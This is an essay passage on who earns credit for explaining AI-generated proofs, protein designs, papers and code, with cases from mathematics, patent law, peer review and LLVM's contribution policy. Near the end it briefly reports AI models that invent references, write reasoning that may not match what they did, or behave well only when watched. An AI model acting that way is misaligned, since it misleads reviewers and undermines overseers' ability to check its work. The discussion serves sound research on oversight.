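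The journal printed a set of replies the next year, many of them hostile. Benoit Mandelbrot accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting to set up a police state. Michael Atiyah objected that credit should depend on how much the idea and the proof each contributed. He noted that better analysts had to replace W. V. D. Hodge's faulty proof of his theorem on harmonic forms, but that this did not reduce Hodge's glory. Albert Schwarz agreed that the prover deserves essential credit but didn't think anyone could fix the shares in advance. He wrote that in one part of quantum field theory a rigorous proof is often a hundred times harder than the informal argument, while elsewhere a careful student could complete the proof. Daniel Friedan asked whether routine proofs deserved more recognition than they already got.

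Schwarz's objection seems right, and any fixed percentage would often be unfair. But the proposal could work without one, as long as explaining a result earns enough credit that someone will want to do it.

### When the proof comes first

In another reply, Saunders Mac Lane gave a possible sequence for understanding mathematics: intuition, trial, error, speculation, conjecture, proof. Readers of Alpöge's Riemann proof were given the proof and have had to work backwards. Today, the equivalent of Jaffe and Quinn's proposal would be for producers to label unexplained results as such and accept that a major share of the credit will go to whoever explains them.

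The case for this is weaker than theirs in one respect. They were mainly concerned about reliability, because mathematicians can't safely build on a theorem that may be false. Anyone can build on a theorem that Lean has checked, so leaving it unexplained does less damage.

But people have even less incentive to explain a machine-checked theorem than they had to prove an announced one in 1993. Someone trying to prove an announced theorem might discover that it was false, and Friedan noted that people get substantial credit for that. Nobody will earn that credit by refuting a theorem that several independent proof-checking kernels have accepted.

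Machine-made results may also leave more credit for other people, because when a company is the only author of a paper, no individual has claimed the ideas in it. A mathematician who finds the main idea in a huge Lean file may well be the first person to have understood it, and her colleagues could decide to treat that as a discovery. Tao, Rubinstein and O'Donnell explained the famous results of 2026 within days, with no promise of a reward. But Tao already has a Fields Medal, and a postdoc who wants a job should still prove a small theorem of her own rather than explain one of OpenAI's minor October papers.

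### Perelman's 68 pages

The best-known quarrel over credit for an explanation concerns the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that if a three-dimensional space is finite and has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point, then it can be deformed into a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman posted a proof in three preprints between November 2002 and July 2003. He used Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing this method.

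Perelman's preprints were 68 pages long and left out many details. He lectured on them in the United States in 2003 and answered questions, but he never sent them to a journal. Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the argument: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. Their three accounts came out between May and July 2006 and totaled about 1,000 pages.

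Cao and Zhu called theirs "a complete proof" and described it as the crowning achievement of Hamilton and Perelman's theory. They had replaced some of Perelman's arguments with their own because they couldn't follow his. Sylvia Nasar and David Gruber reported in *The New Yorker* that the mathematician Yang Le then told journalists in Beijing he gave Hamilton over 50% of the credit, Perelman about 25%, and Cao, Zhu and other Chinese mathematicians about 30%, which adds up to more than 100%. Perelman told the magazine that he couldn't see what Cao and Zhu had contributed. Cao and Zhu later apologised because part of their paper closely matched Kleiner and Lott's notes, and in December they reissued it with a new title, in which they attributed the proof to Hamilton and Perelman.

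The dispute was mainly about whether Perelman's papers were complete. Filling a serious gap in them would mean proving part of the theorem, whereas spelling out a terse but complete proof would be exposition. As long as proofs earn far more credit than explanations, anyone who writes out a terse proof will be tempted to say she completed it.

Most mathematicians decided that the proof was Perelman's. He turned down a Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Institute's million dollars in 2010. He said Hamilton had contributed just as much. The people who explained the proof also got some recognition. The US National Academy of Sciences gave Kleiner and Lott its award for scientific reviewing.

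This argument is much less likely to arise over a proof in Lean, because the kernel has already checked the proof for gaps. But that also means people who explain the proof can't claim to have completed it, so any credit they get will have to be for the explanation.

### What the Harvard summit recommends

Mathematicians have often looked down on exposition. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who called it "work for second-rate minds". The 32 mathematicians at the October summit took nearly the opposite view. Harvard CMSA's report on the meeting says that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution. It recommends that mathematicians stop giving most of the credit to the first demonstration of a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work.

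The participants also want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI's work. This would help a doctoral student whose problem an AI company solves in her third year. If only the first to prove a result gets credit, she would get almost none for her half-finished proof, although she has learned just as much from it.

For hiring, they suggest that applicants might submit explanatory videos or a statement about how they communicate, and that recommendation letters should cover a wider range of work. They also suggest that departments could, for now, accept research statements without future plans, presumably because nobody knows which problems will still be open in a year.

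Departments will find some of this difficult, because a committee can count theorems but has to read an exposition to judge it. The participants admit that their changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads. The committee could guard against expositions written by a model by asking an applicant to explain one of hers at a blackboard. Many departments already invite applicants to give a talk, so this would take little extra time.

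Journals would have to change too. Editors mostly want new theorems, so even an excellent paper that explains a known one can be hard to publish. The summit's participants propose more venues dedicated to exposition, but their suggestion about citations might do more good. Mathematicians who use a theorem normally cite whoever proved it first. The participants think they should cite whatever will help the reader most, and that new expositions should cite earlier ones. An author who relied on the Riemann proof could then cite a good guide to it, and the guide's author would collect the citations that hiring committees already look at. Anyone who cites the guide should also cite the original proof, so that whoever found it still gets credit.

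Citations would also reward the explanation people find most useful rather than the first one. If departments credited the first person to explain an AI proof, mathematicians would post hurried guides to beat each other.

### The Yang–Mills committee

People whose earlier work made a result possible can also lose credit. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the proof to a panel of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the 1993 proposal.

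The committee kept the material private while checking it, which annoyed many mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the computer version was to come out before the 1,147 written pages. The committee put the first part online on 10 November.

By 25 November, the committee had accepted the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer could easily check whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard part was determining whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

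The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Its statement doesn't name that work. A proof checker can't identify who deserves credit, because it confirms only that each step follows. Someone who knows the literature has to recognise the ideas, and can hardly do that before understanding the argument. A late explanation is therefore likely to delay credit to earlier authors.

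Douglas and colleagues argue that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. This seems sensible, since a correction about credit will rarely get as much attention as the original announcement. The drawback is that other people working on the problem may duplicate the work without knowing it. The committee accepted that it shouldn't set this policy on its own and called for an open discussion among physicists. In the meantime, it released everything it still had and marked each item as unassessed.

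### What a patent has to describe

Patent law has tied rewards to disclosure for centuries. An inventor gets the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, and in return has to publish a description of it. In the United States, a patent is invalid unless the description is full and clear enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention.

Courts enforce the rule that a patent must explain how to make and use the invention. Amgen held patents on a whole class of antibodies that lower cholesterol, but it had described only 26 of them, along with methods for finding the others largely by trial and error. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this wasn't enough to support such broad claims.

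An inventor doesn't have to know why an invention works to patent it. The Supreme Court wrote in a 1911 case about rubber tyres that a patentee may be "baldly empirical". A company that patents an AI-designed drug must disclose what the molecule is, how to make it and what it is good for, but it doesn't have to publish the prompts or explain why the molecule binds to its target.

Patent law is stricter about who can be an inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be one. In guidance from November 2025, the US patent office treats AI as a tool and looks for a person who personally formed a definite idea of the complete invention. Someone who gave an AI a problem and got back a finished molecule may have trouble meeting that test.

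Nobody can patent a theorem, because courts treat mathematics as an abstract idea. If mathematicians borrowed patent law's disclosure standard, a Lean file would probably meet it, since a skilled person can use the file to check the theorem and build on it. That standard is therefore a poor model for anyone who wants explanations. The Amgen ruling is more useful, because it limits the reward to what the inventor has disclosed. On the same principle, a company that releases only a certificate should get the credit for the theorem, but much of the credit for the method should go to whoever finds it in the code and explains it.

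### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute comes closer to paying for understanding. Under its current rules, adopted in 2018 and set out in *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution has to get through four stages.

1. A complete solution appears in a qualifying outlet, which normally means a respected journal with named editors and expert referees.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it rigorously.
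3. It gains general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. As evidence, the institute may consider articles, conferences and awards.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and then makes its decision.

None of these stages explicitly requires anyone to understand the solution. Mathematicians already accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a published version of Alpöge's proof would arguably meet the third condition at once. The Clay Mathematics Institute evidently disagrees. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, it predicted an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but said that the principles behind them remain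 valid. If a journal published a readable proof in mid-2027, the institute could award the prize in mid-2029 at the earliest.

The Yang–Mills proof can't win the prize by itself. The institute considers only complete solutions, and the official problem also requires a proof of the "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. This matters less than it seems, because the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't take claims but follows the literature and decides for itself. It especially considers whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, and it can recommend including that person in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could be included,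 since they developed the method that Buckmaster and Alpöge built on. Buckmaster thinks that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

There is no similar provision for people who explain a solution afterwards. The institute can divide a prize among several solvers, but it offered the whole Poincaré prize to Perelman, even though others had published the details he left out.

The question may come up again with the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a number theorist with no connection to Anthropic spends 2027 turning the Lean code into a paper, and a good journal publishes it. Her paper might then start the two-year wait, although Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The institute alone would decide whether she counted as a solver, and it can keep its deliberations secret for 50 years. She could not know in advance whether she would get a share of the million dollars. The institute could reassure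 her by adding a sentence to its rules that lets it recognise later explanations in the same way as earlier insights.

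## Experimental science, software and AI research, where no proof can be checked

Once Lean has checked a theorem, mathematicians can use it even if no one explains it for years. Most other researchers need the explanation sooner, because no program can confirm that a drug is safe or that an experiment supports its author's conclusion. They have to judge a result partly by the explanation its producer gives.

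Suppose a neural network learns to recognise skin cancer from photographs of moles, and correctly classifies 95% of new photographs from a clinic. Doctors often put a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so the network may have learned only to recognise rulers. Testing it on more photographs from the same clinic wouldn't reveal this, because they would have rulers too. Anyone who found out what the network was responding to would see the problem immediately.

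### Opaque models

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. The same process can be opaque to a patient but not to the engineer who built it, and it can become less opaque as people study it. Humphreys also describes a stronger kind of opacity, where the limits of human minds prevent people from ever learning everything relevant. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees.

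*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that people understand how neural networks are trained, and students often write the training program themselves. But the trained network is opaque. Anyone can look at its billions of numbers, but nobody can tell from them why it produces a given output.

Eamon Duede, one of the two philosophers who compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to the answer "42", had earlier argued that scientists can often ignore the opacity of deep learning. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes using a network to find an idea from using its output as the finding. One of his examples is a project on mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space.

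1. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and a whole number called its signature, which they calculate by algebra.
2. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, when chance would have given about 25%, so there was probably something to find.
3. They worked out which measurements affected the predictions most, and three stood out.
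4. They combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and used it to state a conjecture, which they later revised and proved.

Nobody needs to know how the network made its predictions, because the theorem has its own proof. But Duede accepts that opacity is a serious problem when the network's output is itself the result, as with the moles.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan sees link uncertainty as a bigger obstacle than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what a model responds to with the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. As Jensen (2026) summarises her view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a model can show only how something might work until scientists have reduced that uncertainty. Doctors know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer but know much less about whether handwriting is, so a network that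 diagnosed cancer from handwriting would need far more outside evidence than an equally accurate one that used images of moles.

Critics reply that outside evidence may justify relying on a model even if it doesn't explain why the model's predictions are true. That evidence may still not show what the model bases its predictions on. Doctors had excellent evidence that moles and cancer are connected, but they needed to know whether the network was using the moles or the rulers in the photographs.

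### Proteins that bind to their targets

In protein design, a laboratory test can replace much of the explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by attaching to one. On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five human proteins. Specialised programs then chose the amino acids and picked the most promising candidates, and the company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of attaching, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*.

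凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two experiments used partly different targets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 did much better when it had less to design. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions still bound.

The test shows that each of the 35 successful designs sticks to its target under laboratory conditions. A sceptic doesn't have to understand or trust the model's reasoning to accept this. The test is also much more informative than a computer's score. OpenAI said of an earlier protein model, in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that such scores are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean better proteins.

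Someone who only wants a protein that sticks to a target can keep testing designs until one works, but it's hard to know how many she will need to test. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. If the 322 designs were divided evenly among the five targets, she would need to test about seven designs for IL-17A, and nearly 150 for TrkA, to have a 90% chance of a success. For a sixth target she could only guess. Someone who knew why IL-17A was easier might be able to tell whether the new target was more like IL-17A or TrkA.

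Binding also doesn't show that a protein does anything useful. One of the five targets was PD-L1, which tumours use to hold off immune cells. A drug can help by covering the spot where PD-L1 attaches to those cells, but a protein that stuck to the other side of PD-L1 might pass the binding test and still leave the tumour protected. Faisal notes that the preprint has no data on how strongly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic.

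Biologists can run a separate test for each of these questions, and would have to even if they had a good explanation. The explanation would help them decide which tests to run and what to change when one fails. Aspirin had relieved headaches for more than 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins. Prostaglandins protect the stomach, so chemists learned why aspirin upset it and what a gentler drug would have to avoid.

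The GPT-6 models do offer a kind of explanation for their protein designs. 凤凰网 reports that, for a target called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the new protein might interact with it, then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow this. In a passage quoted by らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), OpenAI says the written reasoning and code "suggest" that the models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. "Suggest" is appropriately cautious, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what it did.

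A biologist can test a model's explanation of a protein design as well as the design itself. If the model wrote that binding depends on one particular amino acid, she could replace that amino acid and see whether the protein still binds. The explanation would then be useful whether or not it described how the model came up with the design.

### Papers written by machines

Nobody can conclusively test a finished research paper. A reviewer could repeat the study, but that might take months, so she normally reads the author's account and decides whether to believe it. If an AI system did the study and wrote the account, the reviewer may be the first person to think carefully about either.

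Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe a conference they organised as an experiment. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, though people could be co-authors. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the remaining 253 and scored each from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the models' reviews. The conference accepted 48 papers.

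An automatic check searched the web for every reference in the 253 papers and found matches for a paper's full list in only 111 cases. Some of the missing references may have been real but hard to find, though several authors also complained that their models had invented references. Finding out whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer than this search.

The models greatly reduced the work for human reviewers, who would otherwise have had to read another 174 papers. But the three models differed on what counted as a good paper.

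| Reviewer | Average score it gave | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A paper could reach the human experts with two scores of 3 and a 6 from Gemini. Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert wrote that its experiments were either unfinished or cherry-picked. The models also caught real mistakes. One paper, for example, had named two different genes as its best predictor. Since no human expert reviewed the 174 papers the models rejected, nobody knows how many of them were good.

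These reviewers were 2025 models, and newer models have surpassed them, but using newer models may not solve the problem if they all make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes because the judges' errors overlapped so much.

Human reviewers were missing most serious errors even when people wrote the papers. In one trial described in the same survey, 203 reviewers read a paper with ten major errors and found about a third of them. More than two-thirds didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors out of nine. Peer review therefore relied on authors to catch many errors before submission.

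A machine-written paper can pass this kind of review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that one of three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 and submitted to a workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. They don't think such successes mean much, since a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

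Volume may be a bigger problem than quality. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) quotes an estimate that one automated system can produce a paper for $15, so a thousand papers would cost $15,000. If every paper needed three reviewers for four hours each, a conference would have to find 12,000 hours of expert time.

An author could even benefit from submitting papers she didn't want accepted. AAAI, another large AI conference, has accepted about 21% of its submissions on average. If it kept to that share, a thousand worthless submissions would create about 200 extra places for other papers, including her serious ones.

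To help with the reviewing load, AAAI added AI-generated reviews to its 2026 conference in a pilot that *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes. The organisers planted errors in published papers and found that their system caught more of them than an ordinary language model did. Survey respondents thought such reviews would be useful in future. But the system misread some equations and tables and had trouble distinguishing serious problems from trivial ones, so reviewers still have to work out which objections would justify rejecting a paper.

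### Code that someone has to maintain

Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but their tests cover only the cases they thought of. LLVM is a large open-source project for building compilers, which turn programs into instructions for a computer's processor and also rewrite the programs to make them faster. A contributor might propose, for example, that whenever a program doubles a whole number and then halves it, the compiler should remove both steps.

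This works in every test that uses numbers up to 127. But a program may store the number in eight bits, which hold only 0 to 255 and then start again from 0. Doubling 200 then gives 144, and halving that gives 72. A program that used to produce 72 would now produce 200, and the programmer who relied on the compiler would not know why. Asking the contributor why the change is always safe is a good way to find this mistake before anyone's program breaks.

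LLVM lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to review it. They must also take full responsibility for the work, label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions during the review. The policy bans agents that submit work without a person's approval. It also bans using AI to fix problems set aside for beginners, because those problems are meant to teach people how the project works.

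The policy is meant to protect the maintainers' time. Under LLVM's "golden rule", the benefit of a contribution has to outweigh the work of reviewing it. A contribution that fails this test is "extractive", because whoever sent it is in effect getting free work from the maintainers. The earlier calculation of writing hours and reading hours rests on the same idea, except that a maintainer can't decide not to read, because someone has to accept or reject every change. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, which proposed the policy, says it should give maintainers a useful tool for pushing back against contributions they don't want.

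LLVM treats proofs as a partial exception. One of its examples of a good contribution came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a program still does the same thing after the compiler rewrites it. LLVM's policy calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". Alive2 would have caught the mistake with 200. But a correct change can still make the compiler harder to maintain, so reviewers have to ask about more than correctness.

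Other projects are stricter. During the discussion of LLVM's draft, Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, pointed to QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. In 2025, QEMU's policy was to refuse AI-generated code, with possible exceptions, mainly because nobody could be sure who owned the copyright. Some people in LLVM's community also wanted a stricter rule. DevClass quotes one as saying that an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users".

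There is little good data on how much reviewing AI has added. The best-known figures come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which paid people to report security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described a genuine flaw. Three or four people each spent half an hour or more on every report. At the low end, that is about 30 hours of work for every genuine flaw. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

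Most of those 30 hours were spent on bad reports from people, so AI was only part of the problem. Models have also become far better at finding flaws since then. A maintainer might now receive 20 correct reports, which would be much better for the program's users but take at least as long to deal with.

Even programmers who choose to use AI have to read what it writes. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up its output. LLVM's policy lists this experiment among its influences. The developers knew their projects well and had asked for the code themselves, so a maintainer who gets unfamiliar code from a stranger presumably needs longer. The developers used early-2025 models, so the acceptance rate is probably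 much higher now.

### AI systems that do research on AI

People who read an AI system's research on AI may use it to train the next model or to decide whether that model is safe to release. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stage of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, which describes the company's models and their safety tests, doesn't mention this. Someone judging Luna from the system card alone wouldn't have known that another model had helped train it.

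Kirgis and colleagues also ran the most careful test so far of whether experts can follow and judge research like this. They found two groups of researchers who had written NeurIPS papers that weren't yet public, and gave each group's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. Each group then reviewed the agent's paper on its question. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they were about as qualified as any reader could be.

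One of the questions was about safety. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked about the "personas" that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other question was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one bug that the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script that reproduced every number in their papers. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented any results. But the authors rejected both papers. The conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and the papers scored 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even though the agents had already rewritten them at the researchers' request because the first drafts were so hard to understand.

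David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged" and wrote that this often hid what the agent had done and found. That is a worse problem than an unreadable proof, because mathematicians who couldn't follow the Riemann proof at least knew what it proved. Africa could have run the agent's script and got the same numbers, but he would still have had to work out what they were evidence for.

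The other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, could tell exactly where the argument failed. The agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Nguyen called this a "huge leap". A reader who saw only the conclusion and the reproducible numbers couldn't have spotted it.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats. The caveats probably made the papers more accurate but harder to read.

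The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but both companies have since released much stronger models, which may do better research and explain it more clearly. The time needed to judge the work is likely to remain a problem for longer. Each review took experts days, and a company that runs hundreds of such projects will not have an expert with months of preparation for each one.

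The case for requiring a company to understand such work before acting on it depends on what happens if the work is wrong. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the standards for relying on an opaque model should rise with the harm a mistake could do. A flawed conference paper wastes some readers' time, but a flawed method for making models safe could affect everyone who uses the next model. That model may then do the research on its successor, so a mistake could be carried forward before anyone noticed it.

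On the other side, AI researchers have long used methods they didn't understand. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It made training much faster, and they explained why. Three years later, researchers at MIT found that the explanation was probably wrong. By then nearly everyone was using the method, with good results. A rule requiring explanations would have allowed batch normalisation because of a probably flawed explanation, and might have excluded an equally good method whose inventors admitted they didn't know why it worked.

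A rule would also slow research to the speed at which people can read. If an agent found a better way to detect deception in a model, users would be less safe until someone understood it. A company that waited might also fall behind competitors that didn't. Supporters could reply that slowing research to human reading speed is a large part of what they want.

Whether a result needs an explanation depends largely on whether a test can cover the situation that matters. Suppose an agent rewrites training code to run 10% faster. If the new code produces the same model as the old code, the company can use it without knowing how the agent thought of it. Now suppose the agent proposes a training method meant to keep a model honest when nobody is watching. The company can test the model only by watching it, and the model may be able to detect this. Good test scores are then weak evidence, and the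 company needs a reason to think the method will work outside the tests.

An explanation written by the same agent wouldn't be enough, because a model's account of its own work is hard to trust. LLVM's rule would be a better starting point, since it requires a person who has read the work and can answer questions about it. The company could also have a second team predict, from the explanation alone, the result of an experiment that the agent hadn't run. If the prediction failed, either the explanation was wrong or the team hadn't understood it.

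The personas paper had a result worth treating this way. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent reported that this didn't happen when it trained a model only on the style of such answers. The result was potentially interesting even though the paper was a clear rejection. Before a company relied on it to leave text in that style in its training data, it would need to know whether the style is harmless or the agent's experiment was just too small to show the harm.
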